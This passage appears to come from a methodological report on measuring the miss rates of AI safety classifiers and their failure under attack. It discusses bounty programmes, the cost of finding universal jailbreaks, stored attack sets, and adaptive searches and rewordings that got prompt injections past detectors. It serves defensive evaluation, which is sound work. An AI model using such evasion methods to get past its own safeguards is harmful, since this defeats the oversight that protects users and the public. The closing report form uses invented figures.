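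### Repeating the measurement

Both a miss rate and a forecast go out of date when the traffic changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of requests can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their riskiest requests. A company therefore can't assume that a small change in its traffic leaves the rare failures unchanged.

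Pooling regular samples can tighten the upper limit on the miss rate, but only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a company labels 250 harmful answers a month and finds no misses from January through December. Each month alone supports an upper limit of 1.2%, and the 3,000 answers together support 0.1%. If the company replaced the generator at the end of September, only the last three months describe the current system. Those months contain 750 harmful answers, so the limit rises to 0.4%.

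When only the classifier changes, the company can run the new version on answers it has already labelled, as long as nobody used them to train it or choose its threshold. This requires no new labelling and compares the two versions directly on the same answers. When the users or the generator change, the old answers no longer represent the answers the classifier will check, and the company has to draw and label a new sample.

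## Measuring failure under attack

The obvious denominator for an ordinary miss rate is the number of harmful items in a sample of ordinary output. A failure rate under attack has no obvious denominator, because the attacker decides what to send and how often. Suppose one tester spends ten hours sending the chatbot 500 messages, trying to get answers to eight harmful requests, and gets one answer. The failure rate could correctly be reported as 1 in 500 messages, 1 in 8 requests, one per ten hours, or 100% of testers. A more careful tester might have needed only 50 messages, which would make the rate per message ten times higher for the same classifier.

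Readers can't interpret an attack result unless they know who attacked, what access they had, what time or budget they had, and what counted as success. A complete result might read, "Six of ten experienced testers, who saw only whether each message passed, got a detailed answer within 20 hours each." Shortening this to "The classifier stopped 40% of attackers" would omit almost all of that information.

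In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the same demand in statistical terms. An attack success rate is an estimate, and researchers have to define what it estimates by specifying the success criterion, the range of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two rates that differ on any of these is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

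### Who attacks

The attacker's skill can change a result more than tenfold. For their *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, collected 67 known jailbreak techniques. A program made 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers ran both groups against complete commercial systems and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas.

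| System | Random combinations that were universal | Expert's combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both columns cover the same techniques and systems. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's choices worked about 26 times as often as the random ones.

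It is hard to decide who counts as an attacker. For the first large test of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, from newcomers to experienced red-teamers. They estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. A failure rate per invited person would be less than half the rate per active person. The active participants were still a mixed group, so an average over them would not show what the best few could do.

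### Access and feedback

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's internal workings and can compute how any change to the input would affect them. At the middle level, the attacker can send any input and see numerical scores. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output. The contractors who attacked the injury filter had the middle level of access, and most chatbot users have the lowest.

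Knowledge of the system's design and of the grading also counts as access. Sharma's team described the system's architecture to participants. For most of the programme, participants could submit an attack, learn which of its answers had met the standard for payment, and try again. Sharma and colleagues consider this generous, because a real attacker without scientific training couldn't tell which answers were good. Cunningham and colleagues went further for the two later systems in their study and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which improved the quality of submissions.

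A test can also give attackers fewer advantages than they would have in reality. Bounty participants work under an agreement and often alone, while a criminal group might pool its findings and open new accounts whenever the operator closes one. A report on an attack test should list such differences because they can raise or lower the measured failure rate.

### When the attacker stops

An attacker stops after succeeding, after running out of budget, or when further work no longer seems worth the reward. In Sharma's programme, an answer earned money once it contained half as much relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants had little reason to continue after that, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The programme paid $95,000 in total, with a maximum of $15,000 per report.

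The budget may be an estimate. Sharma's team counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system and calibrated the totals against hours that participants reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is close to the bottom of that range. Participants may have overstated their hours, in which case the classifiers withstood less work than the estimate implies.

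The cost of breaking a system also depends on how attackers divide their budget. Timm and colleagues calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for two hypothetical attackers. One tries each candidate on eight requests and tests it fully only if it works on at least half of them. The other gives every candidate the full test of 103 requests, which is about how many an attacker needs to be confident that it works on 75% of requests in general. For chemical weapons and Grok 4.5, the first attacker would spend about $102 and the second $719. For cyberattacks and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the costs are $581 and about $6,200. Screening candidates before the full test therefore reduces the cost by a factor of 7 to 11 in these cases.

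### What counts as success

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies contrasts a single toxic remark with a universal jailbreak, a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information. Most developers' tests of chemical and biological safeguards look for universal jailbreaks, but their definitions differ.

Cunningham and colleagues classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight target questions, and as a fully universal jailbreak only if it answered all eight. By these definitions, the paper's final system had one high-risk vulnerability and no fully universal jailbreak. But a footnote in the same paper defines universal jailbreaks as those that work on a majority of the target questions, and FAR.AI's definition sets the threshold at 75%, or six of eight. The high-risk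 attack would count as universal under either definition.

The choice of definition can have political consequences. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in June that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model. The company had classified the jailbreak that prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

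The result also depends on how much detail an answer must contain. Of the 113 reports in Sharma's programme, nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest one, and only four answered the hardest. The same classifiers would have looked far stronger if all ten questions had been as hard as the hardest one.

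Attackers will exploit a weak success criterion if that is easier than beating the classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports came from attackers who did this, for example with very long answers that earned points through sheer volume. They believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

A judge can also make equally robust systems look different, even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. Testers therefore need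 to check the judge separately on each system they compare.

### Five ways to express the result

| Measure | Calculation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Success within *k* attempts | Share of harmful requests for which at least one of *k* attempts works | Rises with *k* |
| Time to first failure | Hours, queries or money spent before the first success | Some attackers never succeed |
| Failures per thousand queries | Successful attacks divided by queries sent, times 1,000 | Queries differ in quality and depend on one another |
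| Requests unlocked | Share of a set of harmful requests that one attack opens | Depends on the set |
| Severity reached | Detail and accuracy of the worst answer obtained | Needs expert grading |

Success within *k* attempts is the most common measure in research papers, which often don't state *k* clearly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 attempts at each, and another succeeded on 31% with one attempt at each. A method that succeeds on only 1% of attempts at a request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

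Their own experiments show that repetition alone can produce a high success rate. They asked Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times, without any jailbreak. At a setting that made its answers highly variable, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and some of the questions were hardly harmful. Still, anyone who reports a success rate within 50 attempts should also report the rate for 50 plain repetitions.

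### Time to first failure

Time to first failure more closely reflects the effort an attack requires, but some testers never succeed. If a tester gives up after 20 hours, we know only that the time to first failure is more than 20 hours, which statisticians call a censored time. Leaving out such testers, or recording them as successes at 20 hours, makes the system look weaker than it is.

The standard solution comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. Suppose ten testers have up to 20 hours each, and two leave after five hours.

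| Hour | Testers still trying | What happens | Estimated share yet to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | One succeeds | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | One succeeds | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | Two leave | 80% |
| 8 | 6 | One succeeds | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | One succeeds | 53% |
| 16 | 4 | One succeeds | 40% |
| 20 | 3 | The budget ends | 40% |

At each success, the person running the study multiplies the previous share of testers who hadn't succeeded by the proportion of active testers who still haven't. At hour 8, for example, 80% × 5/6 is 67%. This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a failure rate of 60% within 20 hours. Dividing five successes by ten testers would give 50%, as if the two who left early had tried for the full 20 hours. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes those two would have done as well as the others who were still trying. If they left because they were making no progress, 60% is too high.

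The five successful testers took eight hours on average, but all ten together spent 110 hours, or 22 hours per success. Reporting only the eight-hour average would make the classifier seem much easier to beat than it was.

A single failure rate also doesn't show whether the successes came early or late. *Helpful to a Fault*, a 2026 study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, summarises the curve by the area under it up to the budget limit. The study measures the budget as the number of attack strategies tried in sequence, but the method also works for hours. In the example above, the area is about 6.9 hours out of a possible 20. Equivalently, the average time to first failure is 13.1 hours, counting any time over 20 hours as 20. If all five successes had come in the first hour, the failure rate at 20 hours would be 50% instead of 60%, but the area would rise to at least 9.5 hours.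 The failure rate alone would make the classifier look stronger, even though the testers had beaten it much sooner.

Censoring is most severe when failures are very rare. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces an unsafe output once in a million tries and is tested with ten tries per prompt. Nearly every run will end without a failure. Treating those runs as safe makes the prompts look harmless, but the data only show that failure takes more than ten tries. The paper instead estimates a lower bound on the number of tries until the first unsafe output. That number is still meaningful when each attempt depends on the last, as in a jailbreak.

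### How much one attack opens up

Failures per thousand queries and time to first failure don't distinguish an attack that works on one question from one that works on all of them. The second is much more useful to someone planning a complicated process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a multi-step process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

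Severity has to be measured separately because some attacks make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, with and without two of the attacks that had beaten their older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. An attack that leaves the model wrong two thirds of the time may be of little use to someone who can't check its answers. The difference between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less, and Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

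### Four campaigns against Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues report unusually detailed attack results. Anthropic paid people to attack four systems in turn. The first, the older design, had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The second had a single exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. The third added an initial classifier that uses less compute and selects which exchanges the main one checks. In the fourth, a probe that reads the model's internal activations does the first check and also contributes to the final score.

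The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table gives rates per million to avoid long decimals, with 95% intervals.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries (95% interval) | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 1 |
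| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 0 |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities, like the baseline injury filter's two misses, are compatible with a true average from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing that range by 226,000 queries gives the interval in the table, and its upper end is as high as the older design's.

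*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts by more than half. This matches the counts, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The two campaigns found 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and 24.5% of the queries went to the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally robust, about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities would be expected in its campaign, and there would be a 25% chance of finding two or fewer. The campaign found two. The data are compatible with an exchange classifier that fails anywhere from a twentieth as often as the older design to twice as often.

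The same one-sided test gives a probability of about 11% for the two-stage system against the older design and 15% for the final system. Pooling all three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which lowers the probability to about 4.5%. This is some evidence that the newer designs as a group are better, though the pooling was not planned in advance. Anthropic would have needed about 2.2 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 18.7 and 8.8 vulnerabilities per million queries.

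Even these calculations are optimistic, because queries from one attacker aren't independent. Someone may send thousands of variations on one idea, which either all fail or produce several successful attacks. Suppose the older design's 13 vulnerabilities came from five separate ideas, and the exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities came from two. If we counted ideas instead of vulnerabilities, the rates would be 7.2 and 8.8 per million, and the older design would look slightly better. Timm and colleagues allow for this in their cost estimates by discounting successful attacks that share most of their techniques, since ten versions of one attack reveal fewer weaknesses than ten unrelated attacks.

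The campaigns also differed in ways that affect both counts. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. The smaller rewards may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which would still count as high-risk vulnerabilities. Queries also no longer used up participants' credits, so participants had less reason to limit how many they made. These two changes could lower the rate per query even if the classifier were no better. Other changes, such as the higher maximum reward and the sample questions, could have raised it.

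The final system has the fewest failures per query of the four, but it ranks behind the two-stage system and the exchange classifier on average discovery time. Its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, according to the person who found it. The two-stage system's average was 33 hours, and the exchange classifier's was higher still because one of the two attacks found against it took 100 hours.

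Cunningham and colleagues instead cite the shortest discovery time, on which the final system does best. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be shorter than a single time, even when the systems are equally hard to break. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution averaging 30 hours, the shortest of 13 would average only about 2.3 hours. The researchers preferred the rate per query because they expected the other measures to depend more on the amount of testing.

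These times exclude the work of people who found nothing. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, nearly 60 times the 30 hours that the successful attacker reported. Someone hiring attackers from the same pool would need to plan with the larger figure, although it is very uncertain because it is based on a single discovery.

### What an unbroken system shows

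Nobody in the programme found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Since they found none in 1,700 hours, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that similar people would find at most about one per 570 hours. At that rate, a team would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in 570 hours.

Hours from the same person aren't independent either, so it can be safer to count people. The 183 active participants in Sharma's earlier programme spent an average of about 26 hours each, and none submitted an attack that got all ten questions answered. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/183, or 1.6%, on the share of similar people who could do so with similar effort.

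Both limits apply only to attackers like those who took part. In the bounty programme for the two-stage system, 569,000 queries produced no attack that got answers to all eight questions, which by the rule of three implies a rate of at most one per 190,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result, though accurate for its participants, did not predict what those experts could do. The final system's clean record likewise doesn't show how it would fare against people with the same skills and tools.

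A null result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The classifiers in Sharma's programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. When Anthropic later tested a version of the same two-classifier design with a practical refusal rate, participants found four attacks that got the system to answer all eight questions, taking an average of 27 hours each.

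Timm and colleagues present their null results as lower bounds. Where no candidate was universal, they list the cost of finding one as more than $14,200, using the rule of three to estimate how many candidates an attacker would have to try. The figure is the same for all 12 combinations of system and subject that survived. It depends on how much the team tested, so it can't show which of them is strongest. It also applies only to an attacker who searches at random through this stock of techniques. The team left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, though it describes these methods as especially effective against the best-defended systems.

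### Whether a defence breaks, or how much it costs to break

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computation because they want to know whether an attacker can break a defence at all. They leave the question of how little computation an attack needs to later work. In computer security, evaluators usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that the result reflects the defence and not the limits of one attacker. Tests with too little computation have also misled researchers before. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

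They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but only if it takes more than current technology can supply. They don't consider a classifier secure in that sense if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of ordinary graphics processors for 24 hours.

Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes is more useful to developers than measuring whether one is possible, because nearly every developer's system has so far been jailbroken. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. A test that every system fails can't show whether a year of work on safeguards achieved anything, but a measure of effort can. AISI needed 40 times as much expert time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in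 one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's announcement of these findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as one from minutes to several hours.

Both sides are describing the same curve, *F*(*b*), at different budgets. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes ten minutes on average and that successes arrive at a steady rate. A casual attacker with one hour succeeds 99.8% of the time. If the average time rises 40-fold, the casual attacker's chance falls to 14%, but a determined group with 100 hours still succeeds almost every time.

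The effort needed to find a jailbreak protects less when attackers share what they find. If one person spends 30 hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 others use it, the effort averages less than two minutes per person. The developer may notice the attack and block it, but only if it spreads widely enough to attract attention. Human hours also become a poor measure of difficulty once software does the searching. In February 2026, researchers at AISI reported that automated search had defeated deployed classifiers. An attacker who can automate the work is limited mainly by computation and queries, so a figure in expert hours may greatly overstate the protection.

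## What fixed sets of known attacks can show

Labelling hundreds of thousands of ordinary answers is expensive, and so is paying people to attack a classifier for weeks. Many developers publish a cheaper figure instead. They run the classifier on a fixed attack set, a stored collection of prompts that people used or wrote as attacks, and report the share that gets past it. Jain, Hartmann and Li point out in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks for AI agents use attacks collected before the test.

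This share is a separate quantity from the ordinary miss rate and the failure rate under attack. It is calculated like the ordinary miss rate, but the items come from a collection instead of ordinary use, so the result depends on what the collector included. Although the items are attacks, nobody is searching for a failure of the classifier under test. When the classifier blocks an item, the tester moves on to the next one, whereas an attacker would change the item and try again.

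*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, missed 3.85% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, and concludes that the model "remains robust". The figure shows only that someone who pastes in one random prompt from WildJailbreak will get past Arbiter about 4% of the time. With 20 prompts, the chance of at least one getting past is about 54% if the misses are independent. The test does not measure how often someone would succeed by editing a prompt until it passes.

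### Uses of a stored set

A stored set makes a good regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose an old classifier blocks 960 of 1,000 stored attacks and its replacement blocks 965. Despite the higher total, the replacement may have missed 20 attacks that the old classifier blocked, while blocking 25 that the old one missed. An engineer can read those 20 and find out what went wrong. A new round of red-teaming wouldn't allow this comparison, because the testers would send different messages.

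Stored sets also make it cheap to compare many classifiers on the same items. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, used sets that included 600 attacks spread over several messages, 315 attacks in Bengali, and 1,805 harmless prompts. Hiring people to attack every guardrail equally hard in Bengali would cost far more. The survey counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the generator, so its success rates measure the two together.

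The third use is to estimate protection against copied attacks, since many people who want to misuse a chatbot will paste in a prompt they found online. Young included jailbreaks that had circulated in 2022 and 2023, and the ten guard models he tested in 2025 let 46% of them through on average. A guard that lets old public jailbreaks through offers little protection against copied attacks. Blocking them is weaker evidence that a guard does protect, because it may have learned to recognise only those prompts and others like them.

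### When the training data resemble the test

Public attack sets often end up in training data, and a classifier can then score well on them even if it is easy to fool. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because prompts from the same collection share formatting, length and style that the classifier can learn.

Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, measured the effect in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 collections containing about 105,000 prompts. He trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations and scored them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from collections used in training, but fell to 0.912 when he tested on a collection left out of training entirely. The share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher than the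 attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier could do well by learning which collection a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Testing on whole collections left out of training removes this shortcut, but no attacker adapts to the classifier during the test. Fomin describes this test as a complement to adaptive attacks.

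*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company Protect AI got a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, another public collection. The paper attributes the difference to memorisation, but some of the drop, perhaps most of it, could come from testing the detector on a task it wasn't built for. The detector looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads, and the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are plain requests.

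### One threshold, four sources of attacks

Even without any overlap in training data, the choice of collection can determine the result. The three injection detectors that Biswas tested, each at one fixed threshold, missed these shares of the attacks from four sources:

| Source of attacks | Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections sent as direct prompts | 263 | 55% | 53% | 84% |
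| Harmful instructions in documents | 60 | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Task-changing instructions in documents | 150 | 69% | 69% | 97% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 396 | 14% | 1% | 8% |

The larger Prompt-Guard has a miss rate of 30% on all four sources pooled, 54% without the jailbreaks, and 1% on the jailbreaks alone. These figures are all correct for the same detector at the same threshold. The 22% figure is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 33%, because it comes from only 60 attacks.

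At its fixed threshold, ProtectAI-v2 also blocked 40% of harmless documents, compared with 1% of the prompts used to set that threshold. When Biswas reset the thresholds to block 1% of these documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99% of the task-changing instructions and the larger Prompt-Guard missed 96%. The detectors gave attacks and harmless documents such similar scores that no threshold could separate them well.

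Stored sets also contain attacks that don't work. When Biswas ran the document injections against a small open model with no detector, only 41% succeeded. A detector could therefore have a high miss rate even if it blocked every attack that works. But the attacks that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

Biswas then used an automated rewriter to produce four rewordings of each of 91 injections and kept the one that the detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt-Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and ProtectAI-v2's rose from 65% to 87%. But many reworded attacks no longer worked. The share that both got past the detector and succeeded against the model behind it was only 15% for the larger Prompt-Guard and about 17% for ProtectAI-v2, compared with 23% and 29% for the original wordings in the full set. An attacker could do better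 by keeping the original wording wherever it already got past the detector, and Biswas expects a stronger rewriter to do better too.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues found the largest gaps between the success rates of stored and adaptive attacks. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, whose developers had mostly reported rates near zero. For one defence, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the developers had reported a 2% success rate on the stored attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that handle tasks such as email and travel bookings, but adaptive search reached 96%. The researchers tested each defence largely as its developers had, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences.

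Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, and for these the researchers used AgentDojo throughout. They allowed an automated search up to 800 queries per scenario. After each attempt, the search received the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. These are the success rates with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Detector | Stored attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
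|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The paper's text gives rates above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, but its table lists two of them as 90%. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they make the detectors, especially PIGuard, look easier to beat than they were.

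PIGuard stopped every stored attack, but the search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other three detectors, but the agent's score on its normal tasks fell from 74% to 39% with it in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still provide these modest gains if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

Results with a different agent, GPT-5 Mini, show how a stored set can fail to measure a detector at all. The stored attack never succeeded against this agent, even with no detector, so even a detector that passed everything would have appeared to stop every attack. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, and between 49% and 81% of the time with one of the four detectors, depending on the detector. A tester who uses a stored set should always run it without the classifier first.

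Most outside attackers wouldn't see the confidence scores, but anyone can download Protect AI's detector or PromptGuard and read the scores from a private copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Those are also the attacks a stored set represents best.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run at each. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The collective figure is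 the relevant one if attackers share their findings.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on stored attacks and by letting people attack them, but the tests used different versions of the system. The details below come from the paper by Sharma and colleagues and Anthropic's web page about it.

| Test | Classifiers | Model they guarded | Result |
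|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty programme | Prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | No attack got all ten questions answered |
| Synthetic attack set | Later version built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Covering chemical weapons, version not named | A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four entrants got all eight questions answered, one with a universal jailbreak |

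The prototype's clean record can't be credited to the later version, which refused far less ordinary traffic. The 4.4% figure comes from attacks that a program assembled in advance. Anthropic's web page reports 10,000 attacks, while the paper reports the same result, a block rate above 95%, for a held-out subset of 5,681.

This stored set was better than most. The researchers removed prompts that didn't work on a model without safeguards, and the held-out attacks used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Some of these attacks were designed to get around classifiers. However, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives, so the result may be somewhat better than it would be on new attacks.

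Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. With both of the prototype's classifiers on, 0.5% succeeded. The failure of the other 99.5% can't all be credited to the safeguards, because only about 16% of the same prompts worked on a model with no safety training, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Compared with that model, the safeguards cut successful attacks by a factor of about 32. The later classifiers did even better on these prompts, but the researchers cautioned that this result might not be representative, since participants had written the prompts to get past the prototype.

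The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each requiring a detailed answer to one question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. According to Anthropic's web page, one used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and the other two passed every level without meeting the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the late successes could reflect the money as well as the extra time.

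Nobody could have predicted this outcome from the 4.4%. An attacker who gets one harmful answer can reuse what worked on the next question, so the chances of success on each question aren't independent. If they were independent, at 4.4% each, an attacker would get harmful answers to all eight questions about once in 70 billion tries. The stored set did contain a hint about universal jailbreaks, because no single technique in it got answers to all ten of its questions, but it covered only the techniques the team had thought to include.

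The challenge's failure rate depends on which participants are counted. Anthropic's headline figures cover the 339 participants who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours in total, and about 1.2% of them passed all eight levels. Counting everyone who tried the demo gives 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours, and about 0.03% of those users passed all eight. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout and gave participants an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough. With a deployed system, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them.

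## Reporting the two results

Combining the percentages from these tests into one score can be misleading. Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 harmful items from ordinary output and 100 attack items. The classifier misses 1 of the ordinary items and 60 of the attack items. Its combined miss rate is 61 in 1,100, or 5.5%.

This pooled rate describes neither situation. The classifier passes 0.1% of the ordinary harmful items and 60% of the attack items. A miss rate of 5.5% would be right only for a product where one harmful item in eleven was an attack like these and attackers gave up after a single try. The pooled rate also depends on how many attack items the company happened to collect:

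| Ordinary items (misses) | Attack items (misses) | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1) | 10 (6) | 0.7% |
| 1,000 (1) | 100 (60) | 5.5% |
| 1,000 (1) | 1,000 (600) | 30% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The pooled rate can even rise when the classifier improves. Suppose a new version misses none of the 1,000 ordinary items and only 40% of attack items, but the company has enlarged its attack collection to 300 items. The new version misses 120 of the 1,300 items, or 9.2%, and looks worse than the old one.

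A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. For 61 misses in 1,100 items, it runs from about 4% to 7%, which makes 5.5% look fairly precise. Averaging the two percentages gives 30% regardless of the mix of ordinary and attack items, but that figure doesn't describe the classifier's performance on either kind.

### A form with two blocks

A clearer report gives each measurement its own block and never averages the two. The form below does this for an invented classifier, with made-up numbers. Both blocks cover the same versions of the chatbot and classifier, with the same harm definition, a threshold of 0.5 and the chatbot's own refusals switched on.

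| Ordinary output | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Source and dates of traffic | Random sample of 400,000 answers, one per conversation, 1 to 31 August 2026, taken before any blocking |
| Prevalence | 0.25% |
| Harmful items labelled | 1,000 |
| Misses | 1 |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 0.1% (0.003% to 0.56%) |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% (3,990 of 399,000 harmless answers) |

| Attack | Invented entry |
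|---|---|
| Attackers | 12 paid testers with at least two years' experience |
| Access | Public interface; testers knew the design but saw only whether each message passed |
| Budget | 40 hours each |
| Success criterion | Detailed, accurate answers to at least five of eight severe requests, graded by experts |
| Testers who had succeeded | 1 of 12 by 5 hours, 3 by 10 hours, 5 by 20 hours, 8 by 40 hours |
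| Failure rate at 40 hours (95% interval) | 67% (35% to 90%) |
| Runs left unbroken | 4 of 12, all after the full 40 hours |
| Worst severity | One attack got full answers to all eight requests |

Stored attacks get a separate line, because they are neither a sample of ordinary output nor a search for new failures.

| Fixed attack set | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| 500 public jailbreak prompts that worked with the classifier off | 15 passed, or 3.0% (1.7% to 4.9%) |

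Some entries are useful only together. The four unbroken runs are evidence because each lasted 40 hours; four testers who gave up after an hour would have produced the same count. A reader can calculate from the ordinary-output entries that the classifier correctly blocked 999 answers and wrongly blocked 3,990, so only about one in five of the blocked answers should have been blocked.

If a company hasn't measured something, it should write "not measured" in that row rather than delete the row, because readers are much less likely to notice a missing row.

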